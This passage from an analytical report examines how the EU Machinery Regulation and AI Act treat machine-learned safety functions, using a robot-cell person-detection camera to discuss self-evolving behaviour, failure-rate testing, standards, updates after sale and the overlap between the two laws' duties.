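Skilled people may be scarcer than laboratories. According to Yu, traditional safety teams may lack experience in validating models, analysing bias in data and interpreting AI systems, and the tools for simulating and monitoring such systems over time are still emerging. He was describing safety engineering in general, but notified bodies recruit from the same profession. In February 2026, the coordination body for machinery notified bodies had groups for woodworking machines, presses, refuse trucks and several other products, including safety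 components, but none for machine learning. An ad hoc working group had written the guidance on points 5 and 6.

Demand is just as uncertain. If "self-evolving" covers only systems that learn in use, very few makers may apply under points 5 and 6, although makers of detectors that do not learn in use need a notified body for now either way.

Notified bodies can issue certificates under the Machinery Regulation before it applies in full, but manufacturers can use them only from 20 January 2027. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery counts a certificate's five-year validity from the date of issue. A certificate issued on 20 July 2026 could therefore be used for at most four and a half years.

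A backlog at the notified bodies does not exempt a firm that applies too late from the compulsory outside assessment. Member states can allow machines to be sold without that assessment only during a formally declared emergency in the EU's internal market, and only if the EU has designated the machines as relevant to the crisis.

An unexpired certificate under the old Machinery Directive may help some firms, but it shows only that the camera met the directive's requirements. The Machinery Regulation requires more in some areas, such as self-evolving systems, and does not state whether the certificate is enough there for new units sold after January 2027. A firm that plans to rely on its certificate should ask its notified body now.

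## Showing that a machine-learned safety function is safe

A notified body that examines the robot-cell camera has to judge it against Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which sets no minimum detection rate. The annex contains general rules for control systems, a few of them written with machine learning in mind, and the manufacturer must show that its network meets them. Engineers have had decades to work out how to do this for conventional safety devices, but they still disagree about what to measure for neural networks.

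### What Machinery Annex III demands

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that might arise during the product's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. For example, if a camera adjusts itself to the light, the manufacturer must consider how it will behave after a winter of dim light. Taken literally, the clause does not cover unintended evolution, such as a camera that gradually stops reacting to people because staff carelessly cancel its alarms. The gap is small, because the manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and careless cancelling is easy to foresee.

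Section 1.2.1 of the annex, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to fix the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A camera that loses its picture can meet this requirement by stopping the robot. The requirement is much harder to meet when the picture is clear but the network's answer is wrong, because the camera detects no fault that would trigger a stop.

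Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet further requirements. They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, a limit that matters more for a learned motion planner than for a camera. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

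The section requires two kinds of record:

| Record | Content | Kept for | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision data | Data on the safety-related decision-making of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Control systems with self-evolving behaviour |
| Software log | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | All control systems |

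Both records are kept only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A forklift driver who wants to know why the emergency brake failed could not use these rules to demand the data, but an authority investigating the accident could.

Annex III does not specify what a decision record must contain. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes about 315 million a year, so few manufacturers will want to keep them all. Saving only the pictures around each stop would capture false alarms but not missed detections, because a missed detection does not trigger a stop. A better design would hold the last few minutes of pictures in memory and save them when another device, such as a collision sensor or the emergency stop button, signals a problem.

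The annex also requires manufacturers to let users test safety functions, where applicable. A technician can test a light curtain by pushing a rod into the beams. A technician who walks in front of the camera learns only that it is on and can detect that person in those clothes and that lighting.

### Can a safety function go on learning?

The camera that keeps training in the factory changes its own settings each time its weights change, and any such change might make it miss someone it would have detected the day before. Section 1.2.1 bans only changes that "could" lead to a hazardous situation, but that is a low threshold. The manufacturer would have to show before sale that no change from training can take the camera outside the limits in the risk assessment. Tests on the finished product cannot show this, because they cannot cover weights the camera has not yet learned.

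Some restricted kinds of learning could probably pass assessment. The manufacturer might run a frozen network and a learning network side by side and stop the robot if either detects a person. The learning network could then add stops but never prevent one that the frozen network triggers. This would reduce missed detections but could not reduce false alarms, which staff would most like the camera to unlearn. Extra stops can also cause harm, since an abrupt stop can make a robot drop its load.

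A manufacturer could also let the camera adjust a single threshold within a range and test both ends of that range. This works for one number with a predictable effect, but not for the millions of weights in a network.

Another option is to let a copy of the network learn in the background, disconnected from the stop circuit. An engineer would test the copy and release it if it did better. This easily meets the rule, but the network that protects people then changes only when an engineer releases an update.

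A safety function that freely rewrites its own detection rules therefore seems to be unlawful in practice, although nothing in the Machinery Regulation bans learning as such. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) describes one proposed way to approve such systems, called dynamic certification, in which assessors approve a system for certain uses and contexts, test it repeatedly, and revise what is approved as evidence comes in. None of the regulation's procedures works this way.

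### How engineers measure a safety function

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) explains how the main standards are related. ISO 12100 sets out the general method for assessing and reducing risk in machines. For software, it refers to IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems in every industry. Two standards for machine controls, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, derive from IEC 61508.

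These standards grade a safety function by how reliably it must work. ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e, with e the strictest, and the IEC standards use safety integrity levels (SIL). The risk assessment determines the level, so a function that prevents deaths needs a higher level than one that prevents bruises.

Each level limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves people unprotected, for example because a relay sticks and the robot keeps its power. A false alarm does not count. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the performance level depends on the following:

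- the system's architecture, including any redundancy
- the mean time until a channel fails dangerously
- the share of dangerous failures that the system detects itself
- its resistance to faults that disable several channels at once
- the resulting probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

#### Proving a rate by testing

To show by testing alone that its camera has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for performance level d, a manufacturer would have to run it continuously for about 340 years without a dangerous failure. This assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, so that the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), and that the test is long enough that a camera exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3 / λ, which is about three million hours when λ is one in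 a million.

The same calculation for the other levels gives these figures:

| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Running time of one device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | 1 | 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
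| e | 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |

If the safety function misses one person during the test, the manufacturer needs to extend it to about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim for level d.

A thousand cameras running day and night would record three million hours in about four months, so a firm with many customers can collect that much data. But the cameras must all run the same software, and each site would need a second, more accurate way to detect people, because a camera's own records would not show when it missed someone.

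Testing in an empty cell also doesn't show whether the function detects people. If workers enter ten times an hour, one dangerous failure per million hours equals one missed entry in ten million. A test needs about 30 million entries without a miss to show that rate.

#### Calculating a rate instead

The manufacturer of a light curtain calculates its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, rather than testing it for 340 years. Suppose a channel fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or about 3.8 times per million hours. If the device detects 90% of these failures and stops the machine in time, about 0.38 per million hours remain, which is within level d. The standard's full calculation adds several refinements.

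This method works for the camera's lens, chip and output relay, but not for its neural network, because no table lists how often a given set of weights misses a crouching person.

### Does a failure rate make sense for a network?

Functional safety standards distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A transistor wears out at an unpredictable moment, so its failure is random. A programming error causes systematic failures, because it is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. The standards limit the failure rate of hardware, and they control software errors mainly by prescribing how developers must specify, review and test their work.

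*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) gives the traditional view that the failure probability of software cannot be measured directly, so the safety integrity level determines how rigorous the development process must be. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends this objection to AI, arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. A team that concentrates on estimating a failure probability may not find out why the network fails to detect people wearing a certain coat.

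By contrast, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that developers should estimate how likely the remaining systematic faults are to become active. Standards set numerical targets for a whole safety function, and a systematic fault adds to the function's actual failure rate just as a worn relay does. The argument is strongest for learned components, because some faults almost certainly remain in them and good statistical methods exist for estimating how often those faults will cause failures.

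*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes applying IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for safety-related sensors, to a neural network that measures distance, because the network's output, like a sensor's, varies with the environment. The specification treats a sensor's output as a probability distribution and limits the probability of a dangerous output. The limit depends on the permitted hourly failure rate and on how often the function has to act.

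*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) takes a middle position. It acknowledges that an American military standard and the main standard for aviation software both warn against quantifying software errors in this way, but argues that AI developers need a rough idea of the reliability they are aiming for.

The sceptics are right that a frozen network does not fail at random. Whether it fails depends on the scene in front of the camera, so any failure rate applies to the network and its surroundings together. Three million hours without a failure in brightly lit halls are weak evidence that the network will work in a dim warehouse. Errors also come in clusters. If the network misses a person in one picture because of their coat, it will probably miss them in the next fifty, so taking ten pictures a second does not give it ten independent chances to detect them.

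The measured rate is still useful because workers care how often the camera misses them, whatever the cause. A network that misses one entry in a thousand is unsuitable for this cell, however carefully its developers worked. A measured rate can be enough to reject a camera, but it can support accepting one only alongside a description of the conditions under which the manufacturer measured it. A hardware failure rate should never replace the measured miss rate.

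### How engineers work around the problem

#### A conventional monitor around the learned part

The best-established approach is to keep machine learning out of the safety function. The mobile robot with a learned planner and a conventional laser scanner is an example, provided the scanner protects against the planner's mistakes. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a broadly similar project, in which the German research institute developed a safety architecture for Hitachi to integrate AI-based controls safely into industrial robots.

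Machine learning can also be useful alongside a safety function without being part of it. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) trains networks on data recorded during work to estimate how much a robot will slow down at given positions of the robot and the human. As long as the original safety function still sets the speed, a wrong estimate cannot injure anyone.

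A monitor needs a safe state to switch the machine to. A robot arm has one because it can stop and stay where it is, but a walking robot may fall over when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that research on such robots has focused on keeping them upright or limiting damage from a fall, rather than on a certified protective stop.

A monitor does not help much with the robot-cell camera, because it would have to detect people itself to catch the camera's missed detections. If a light curtain could do that without disrupting the work, the builder would not need the camera. A partial backup is still possible. For example, the camera might decide when the robot slows down, while a conventional scanner close to the robot triggers the final stop. The camera then adds comfort and speed, and a missed detection is less dangerous.

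#### A defined operating range

If the builder does need learned detection, the next step is to specify where it has to work. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) does this for a case very like the robot cell. The network monitors an indoor area that workers and automated vehicles share with a robot arm, and it must stop the arm for a person but not for a vehicle.

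The team described the operating range in three parts: the environment (such as lighting and dust), moving things (such as people and what they carry), and the scenery (such as objects that may hide somebody). They assumed that people walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second and move their limbs no faster than 2 metres per second.

The layout of the cell depends on these numbers. Suppose the camera takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person and the robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.28 metres in that time, so the camera must detect people at least that far from the danger, plus a safety margin. If the manufacturer reduces false alarms by waiting for two more pictures at ten per second, the required distance grows by 32 centimetres. A running worker moves faster than assumed, so the builder must prevent running, allow more space or justify the assumption.

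The operating range also helps to meet the rule that the risk assessment must fix the limits of a safety function. But Kurzidem and colleagues found it hard to set a requirement for the network itself. Their top-level requirement was that a forceful collision between arm and person be improbable. They considered it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model from such a goal at the outset, because machine learning is most useful where nobody can write a full specification. For example, nobody can write rules that fully describe what a human looks like, so the training data serve as the specification.

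They therefore recommend working in cycles of setting requirements, collecting data, choosing a model, measuring it and dealing with its weaknesses. If the network cannot meet a requirement, the developers renegotiate it with the people involved. That is sound when the outcome is a narrower operating range, such as a cell with better lighting. It would not be acceptable to tolerate more collisions, because a manufacturer and its customer cannot negotiate the requirements in Annex III.

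#### A frozen model with controlled updates

Freezing the weights before sale solves several legal problems. The camera cannot make a prohibited dangerous change by itself, the tested version is the one in use, and the five-year log records which version was running on the day of an accident. The manufacturer can also correct the camera by restoring an earlier version. However, a frozen network cannot adapt when the factory changes its uniforms or lighting, so somebody has to notice the drop in performance and issue an update.

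#### An assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim, such as "the robot will not strike a person", to smaller claims and then to evidence. For this claim, one branch might cover the stop circuit and its calculated failure rate, another the training data, and a third the test results within the operating range. Readers can then see which claims rest on measurement and which on judgement.

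Showing that a machine-learned safety function is safe depends heavily on judgement. Kurzidem and colleagues consider test data limited and open to interpretation, so they think qualitative arguments are necessary, for example about how robust the network is to image noise. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* adds evidence from use after sale, which can show whether real operating conditions resemble the tested ones.

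Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland about tools that explain a network's decisions. The experts found these tools helpful for discovering biases and errors during development, but expected little from them in certification, which requires complete and correct information about a system. For example, a heat map of the pixels that influenced a decision does not show whether the network responded to a worker's outline or to the colour of the overalls. Formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a network mathematically, is more rigorous, but according to the same study it is often hard to apply to real networks because of their size.

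An assurance case can be persuasive but wrong, so the assessor has to look for missing branches in the argument. For example, a case that omits people lying on the floor may look complete to anyone who has not thought of them.

### What has been built so far

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network monitored a robot workstation in a working factory. It divided the surroundings into a stop zone over the workspace and a slow-down zone reaching 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. It stopped the robot if it predicted that more than 0.1% of the stop zone was occupied, and reduced the robot's speed to 70% if it predicted the same for the slow-down zone. Workers who came to load or unload parts triggered it repeatedly.

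The low threshold is sensible because it reduces misses, though it causes more false alarms. The slow-down zone gives less protection than it might seem to, because a person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses it in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The developers also checked the system against limits for robots with force low enough that some contact is tolerable, so the margins may suit their robot. They call the monitor a research prototype and leave certification for later.

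Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes another prototype, a camera-based person detector meant to outperform light barriers where people and robots work together.

The Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its AI camera sensor, NeuraSafe, had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. The sensor detects a person in a critical zone and stops the machine or prevents it from starting. Invanta called it the first certified camera sensor of its kind in the world.

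SIL 1, the lowest level, allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. That is ten times as many as performance level d allows, so the sensor on its own would not suit a robot that can kill. Invanta's announcement gives no failure rate and no explanation of how the certifier dealt with the network's missed detections, which is what a notified body would most like to know. The company said it was working towards higher levels.

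A conventional rating shows how large the remaining gap is. According to All About Industries, the ultrasonic sensor ADAR has reached SIL 2 and performance level d, with a probability of dangerous failure below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Exida, a notified body, has also issued the sensor a type-examination certificate under the old Machinery Directive.

Showing such a rate by testing would take about 20 million failure-free hours, or 2,300 years. Under IEC 61508, a figure of this kind covers random hardware failures, not how often a sensor with working electronics misses a person. If the manufacturer of an AI camera quotes a similar figure, a buyer should ask whether it refers to hardware failures or missed people.

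### The state of the standards

No harmonised standard yet explains how to show that a machine-learned safety function is safe. Technical standards could settle much of this question by prescribing tests.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is the most relevant published document. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. Becker and colleagues point out that technical reports like this one contain information but no normative requirements.

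Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same scope for it as for the report, plus considerations on how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Kurzidem and colleagues wrote in the same month that the specification could not yet be used.

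ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, is under revision. Kurzidem and colleagues report continuing work on machine learning in that standard and the ones it refers to. So far, these documents mainly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software and give little advice on suitable models, error reduction or measurements. An accompanying technical report from 2021, ISO/TR 22100-5, covers machine learning in machine risk assessment but leaves out safety functions that use AI, so it does not help with the camera.

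The specification for sensors is further along. IEC's *Varnost strojev* ("Safety of machinery", 2026) is a draft European standard, prEN IEC 62998-1, for sensors that protect people. It connects a sensor's performance to performance levels and safety integrity levels. Kurzidem and colleagues used the earlier specification to assign a performance level to their network's part of the task.

| Document | Status | Use for a learned safety function |
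|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Describes methods, sets no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026 | Intended to set requirements |
| EN ISO 12100 | Published; revision under way | General risk assessment |
| ISO/TR 22100-5 | Published in 2021 | Excludes AI safety functions |
| prEN IEC 62998-1 | Draft, 2026 | Sensors that protect people |
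| AI Act standards | Quality management published, the rest in development | General requirements for high-risk AI |

Only a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity, so the two technical reports, the unfinished ISO/IEC TS 22440 and the draft for sensors cannot give one in their present form. EN ISO 12100 is a published standard, but it does not cover how to test a neural network.

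Machine manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, so the new quality management standard will help them once it is cited in the Official Journal. But that standard covers how a firm organises its work, so meeting it cannot show that a particular camera detects people.

The car industry is ahead of the machinery industry here, with a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. Kurzidem and colleagues took their development cycle from it. A machine manufacturer can use its methods too, but must justify them itself, because following a specification for cars creates no legal presumption that a robot complies.

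### Updating a network after sale

When a new version of the network has different weights, evidence from the old version does not automatically carry over, even if it covers three million hours of good operation. The manufacturer can quickly replay recorded pictures through the new version to check whether it still handles the cases the old one did. Pictures used in training no longer count as an independent test, so the manufacturer has to keep some out of training.

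The law asks a different question, namely whether the change is a "substantial modification", and the two laws define the term differently.

| | Machinery Regulation, Article 3(16) | AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that do not count | Those the manufacturer foresaw or planned | Those foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment |
| Special rule for systems that keep learning | None | Changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation |
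| Effect the change must have | A new hazard or greater risk that requires certain additional protective measures | It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the intended purpose |
| Consequence | Whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties | The system needs a new conformity assessment |

Under the AI Act, the provider of a system that keeps learning can describe in its technical documentation, before the initial assessment, how the system may change and how well it must still perform. Changes within that description need no new assessment, so the assessor examines the description too.

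The Machinery Regulation requires only that the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change, and does not specify where the manufacturer must record the plan. A firm could claim afterwards that it had always meant to retrain its network, but an authority would probably ask for proof. The best proof is a dated update plan in the technical file.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and it is not among the provisions that the European Union told the Commission to reflect in the new machinery requirements. The Commission could still add a similar rule on its own initiative, and it has good reason to. The Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification was clearly written with guards and stability in mind, so it works well for changes such as fitting a bigger motor to a saw but badly for replacing the model weights in a camera.

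A planned update must still meet the safety requirements. The regulation defines a product's lifetime to include digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, and protective measures must aim to eliminate risk throughout that lifetime. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its camera twice a year must therefore consider in its original risk assessment how an update might go wrong. It might, for instance, commit to releasing a new version only if that version detects everyone the old one detected in the test pictures, and to restoring the old version if customers report new misses.

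A manufacturer that has reason to believe an update has made the camera unsafe must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the camera, and must inform the national authorities if there is a risk to people. These duties apply whether or not the update was a substantial modification.

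## Duplicated duties and missing duties

The legislature moved machinery to Section B of AI Act Annex I partly because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. Yet it wrote in recital 37 of the same amending law that the AI Act complements the product laws in that annex "without duplicating them". Both statements can be true only if the laws can overlap without imposing the same duty twice.

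### What counts as duplication

In the strict sense, two laws duplicate a duty if a manufacturer that has met it under one law has nothing left to do for it under the other. For example, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both require a technical file. One file can largely serve for both, though the manufacturer still has to check that the two sets of requirements match.

More often, both laws regulate the same subject but require different things. For example, both require records from the robot-cell camera, but they differ on which events it must record, for how long and for whose benefit. The comparison below calls such duties complementary because they arguably guard against different failures, though a manufacturer may see two jobs on one subject as duplication.

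A manufacturer may also have to prove the same thing to two authorities. This is expensive even if the duties are identical, because the authorities can disagree. The AI Act largely prevents this duplication for products in Section A. One notified body examines the product and its AI together, and Article 74(3) makes the product's market surveillance authority responsible for the AI too, unless the member state chooses another.

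Section A products also benefit from rules against duplicated paperwork. Manufacturers can build the AI Act's risk and quality management into their existing systems. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must identify, by 2 August 2027, where a product law protects people at least as well as an AI Act duty, so that the duty can be limited. The legislature removed all the AI Act duties for machinery and told the Commission to put counterparts into the Machinery Regulation, rather than leaving machinery in Section A and having the Commission limit the duties one at a time.

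### The two laws duty by duty

The table compares the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, as they will apply to Section A products, with those in the Machinery Regulation before the Commission adds anything to it.

| Subject | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Continuous process over the system's life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights | Repeated assessment during design, covering health and safety | Complementary |
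| Data quality | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, which the provider examines for bias | No rule on the quality of the data | Only in the AI Act |
| Documentation | Technical file, kept for ten years | Technical file, kept for at least ten years | Duplicated, except for some detail on the AI |
| Logs | Automatic record of events; the provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Decision data for one year, software versions for five | Complementary |
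| Transparency | Instructions give the system's accuracy and known limitations | Instructions cover safe use and remaining risks | Complementary |
| Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Stop controls; people can always correct a self-evolving machine | Complementary |
| Accuracy and robustness | Appropriate level, which the instructions declare | Faults and errors in the control system must not create hazardous situations | Complementary |
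| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks, including manipulated data and inputs | Protection against corruption and foreseeable attacks that create a hazard | Duplicated as far as safety is concerned |
| Quality management | Documented system for every provider | Full system only under module H | Complementary |
| Monitoring after sale | Systematic collection of performance data under a written plan | Sample tests and a complaints register where appropriate | Complementary |
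| Incident reporting | Report of every serious incident | Report of a non-conforming product that presents a risk | Only in the AI Act |

Only the documentation and cybersecurity duties come close to strict duplication. An example of the cybersecurity overlap is a patterned jacket designed to make the camera's network overlook its wearer. The AI Act expressly covers inputs designed to fool a model. The Machinery Regulation does not mention them, but it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazardous situation, so the engineer has to solve the same problem under either law.

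The risk management duties also partly overlap. Both laws require the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate risks and reduce them in repeated rounds. The machinery assessment covers what the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale, while the AI Act's process continues after the sale and includes what the provider learns from the system in use.

#### After an accident

The laws differ most after something goes wrong, for example if the camera misses a worker in a dark coat and the robot crushes her hand.

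Under Article 73 of the AI Act, *Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider would have to inform the market surveillance authority as soon as it had established that the camera probably contributed to the accident. It would have at most 15 days from learning of the accident, or 10 if the injured woman had died. This duty would apply even if the camera met every requirement.

Article 10(9) of the Machinery Regulation applies only if the manufacturer has reason to believe that the camera does not conform. If the notified body had accepted a small rate of missed detections, the manufacturer might conclude that the accident fell within that rate and report nothing. The factory would probably have to report the injury under national workplace law, but an inspector who sees only that accident cannot know that the same camera has missed people in dark coats in three other countries.

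The duties before an accident differ similarly. Article 72 of the AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's lifetime. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to test samples of products already on the market "when deemed appropriate" given the risks, and leaves that judgement largely to them.

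### What the Commission must add

Under the new text in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of that regulation. These must reflect the relevant requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act, which runs from risk management to cybersecurity, as well as its Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring and Article 73 on incidents. Together, these provisions cover every subject in the table.

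The Commission must ensure a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act. For Section A products, it may limit an AI Act duty only where the product law gives equivalent or higher protection. "Consistent" sounds looser than "equivalent or higher", and it probably lets the Commission reword and merge duties but not drop a whole subject.

Some rewording is necessary, for example on human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the person overseeing a system be able, as far as appropriate, to disregard or override its output. If the camera has just stopped the robot, overriding the camera could mean restarting the robot with somebody inside the cell. But the Machinery Regulation requires protective devices that are not easy to bypass. A sensible requirement would let people stop the robot at any time but restart it only after checking that the cell is empty. A provision written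 for all high-risk AI cannot deal with such cases, which is a good argument for rules specific to machinery.

#### Organisational duties in a design annex

Article 3(14) of the Machinery Regulation defines the essential requirements in Annex III as provisions on design and construction. Quality management, monitoring and incident reporting are company activities, some of which take place years after the design is finished. A manufacturer could therefore object that they do not belong in the annex, but the objection would probably fail because the legislature expressly ordered them.

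In a type-examination, a notified body checks a design and a specimen against Annex III. It is unclear whether the body would have to refuse a certificate for a good camera because the manufacturer had no procedure for reporting accidents. New duties such as accident reporting would fit much better under module H, which covers the whole quality system.

#### Discrimination without danger

Suppose the camera detects everyone reliably, so nobody is in danger, but it gives three times as many false alarms for workers who wear headscarves. The robot keeps stopping, so these workers load fewer parts and lose their bonus.

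The AI Act's rules on data require the provider to look for biases like this one. The Commission's power, however, is to add "health and safety requirements". In using it, the Commission must reflect the rules on data and take account of the AI Act's objectives, which include fundamental rights, so it has grounds to cover the false alarms. A manufacturer could object that a bias that does not affect safety falls outside the power. The Commission might avoid the dispute by covering only biases that affect detection, which would leave the lost bonus to discrimination law.

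#### The timetable

Before adopting the act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object and can extend that period by another two. For the act to apply by 2 August 2028, the Commission would have to send it to them by about 2 June 2028, or by 2 April to allow for an extension. Even the earlier date would leave manufacturers very little time to redesign a product and have it assessed.

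The Commission does not appear to have published a draft or opened a consultation by early December 2026. Its expert group on machinery discussed the pending omnibus laws on 27 April, before negotiators agreed on the move to Section B. According to the Commission's minutes, officials referred anyone with concerns to Parliament and the Council.

If the Commission misses the deadline, or if Parliament or the Council objects, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not return, because machinery will still be in Section B. An EU institution or a member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but a judgment would take time. The legislature wanted to avoid a "legal gap", yet it provided nothing to fill one if the Commission's act is late. Delay is a realistic possibility, since the Commission missed the AI Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification and published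 only a draft, in May.

#### Models already on sale

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a model of high-risk AI system that reached the market before 2 August 2028 can stay on sale after that date without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. According to Recital 39 of the amending law, one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model.

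This rule gives relief only from the AI Act. The new duties for machines will be in the Machinery Regulation, which requires each unit to meet Annex III when the manufacturer places it on the market. Unless the Commission adds a transitional rule, a lift manufacturer could still sell an old obstacle-detection network in 2029, while the maker of the robot-cell camera would have to update its network to meet the new requirements. In that case, the move to Section B might make the law stricter for some machinery firms. Manufacturers will presumably ask for a similar grace period, which the Commission could justify as "consistent" with the AI Act.

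### What the list leaves out

#### Suppliers and users

Few camera makers train a network from scratch. If one licenses a network from a software company, Article 25(4) of the AI Act would require the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the camera maker needs. The July 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, but Article 25 is not on the Commission's list. The camera maker must therefore negotiate for details of the training data, which its technical file may have to describe, and a small firm may not get them. The camera maker is better off if the supplier's product is a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, because the provider must still give documentation to firms that build on it. Article 2(2) limits the AI Act's rules for systems, not those for models.

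Article 26 of the AI Act covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. A factory using a high-risk camera would have to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the camera, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell the manufacturer about risks. An employer would also have to inform workers and their representatives before using the system. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties, because it regulates manufacturers, importers and distributors and leaves the use of machines to other laws.

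Those other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to assess risks, train workers and consult them when introducing new technology. It does not require employers to keep an AI system's logs or report a missed detection to the manufacturer. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility for new risks must rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with workers. Current law gives the manufacturer this responsibility, and workplace law gives it to the employer for most of what the employer does. But neither has to pass on the information the other needs to find a fault.

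#### Registration and help for small firms

The list also omits registration in the EU database, but this removes no duty for machinery. Article 49 of the AI Act requires registration for the uses in AI Act Annex III, not for AI that is high-risk because of the product it protects.

Small firms might lose a concession, though. Article 63 of the AI Act lets small and medium-sized enterprises meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. Only microenterprises could do this before the July amendment. The Commission's list includes the duty itself, in Article 17, but not Article 63. Unless the Commission also copies the concession, a small maker of robot cells could face a heavier duty than a small maker of lifts.

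#### Penalties and the powers of authorities

A company that breaches the AI Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a machine builder with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €600,000.

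These fines don't apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Under Article 50 of the Machinery Regulation, each member state sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive and may include criminal penalties for serious infringements. Member states had until 20 October 2026 to notify the Commission of their rules. The same breach can therefore cost a firm much more in one country than in another. The Commission cannot harmonise these penalties through its delegated act, because its new power covers only Annex III.

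The power to take a product off the market may matter more than the fines, since recalling every camera in Europe would probably cost a manufacturer more than most fines. To use this power well, an authority has to find out what is wrong with the network. The AI Act gives authorities access to the training, validation and test data. The Machinery Regulation gives them access to the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check conformity. However, it defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which hardly fits a network's few million weights.

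An authority can still demand all the information necessary to demonstrate conformity. For a neural network, that arguably includes the weights and test data. A manufacturer would be able to contest such a demand more easily than under the AI Act.

### From January 2027 to August 2028

For about eighteen months, until the new AI requirements apply, manufacturers of learned safety functions will have to meet the current Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a news article by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, the essential requirements still apply in full even though no harmonised standard on AI exists under the regulation yet.

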